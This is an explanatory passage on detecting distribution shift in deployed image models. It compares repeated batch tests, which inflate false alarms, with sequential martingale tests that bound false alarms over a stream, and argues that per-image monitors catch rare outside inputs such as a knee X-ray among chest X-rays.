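Checking batches repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on a new batch every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days even if nothing changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* warns that tests designed to be run once raise far too many false alarms when a team repeats them.

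Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream. One kind keeps a running score called a martingale, which starts at 1, never goes below zero and has no tendency to grow while the data distribution stays the same, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) reports two false alarms at this threshold in 300 simulated aircraft taxiing trials without shift. In a separate experiment, the method detected a changed camera angle in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 time steps.

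That delay may be acceptable for deciding when to retrain a network, but a router has to choose a branch for every image, including the first. A batch monitor can also miss a rare outside input. One knee X-ray with a graininess of 10 raises the average graininess of 1,000 chest X-rays by about 0.01, which is well within ordinary variation. A monitor that checks each image would reject it immediately.
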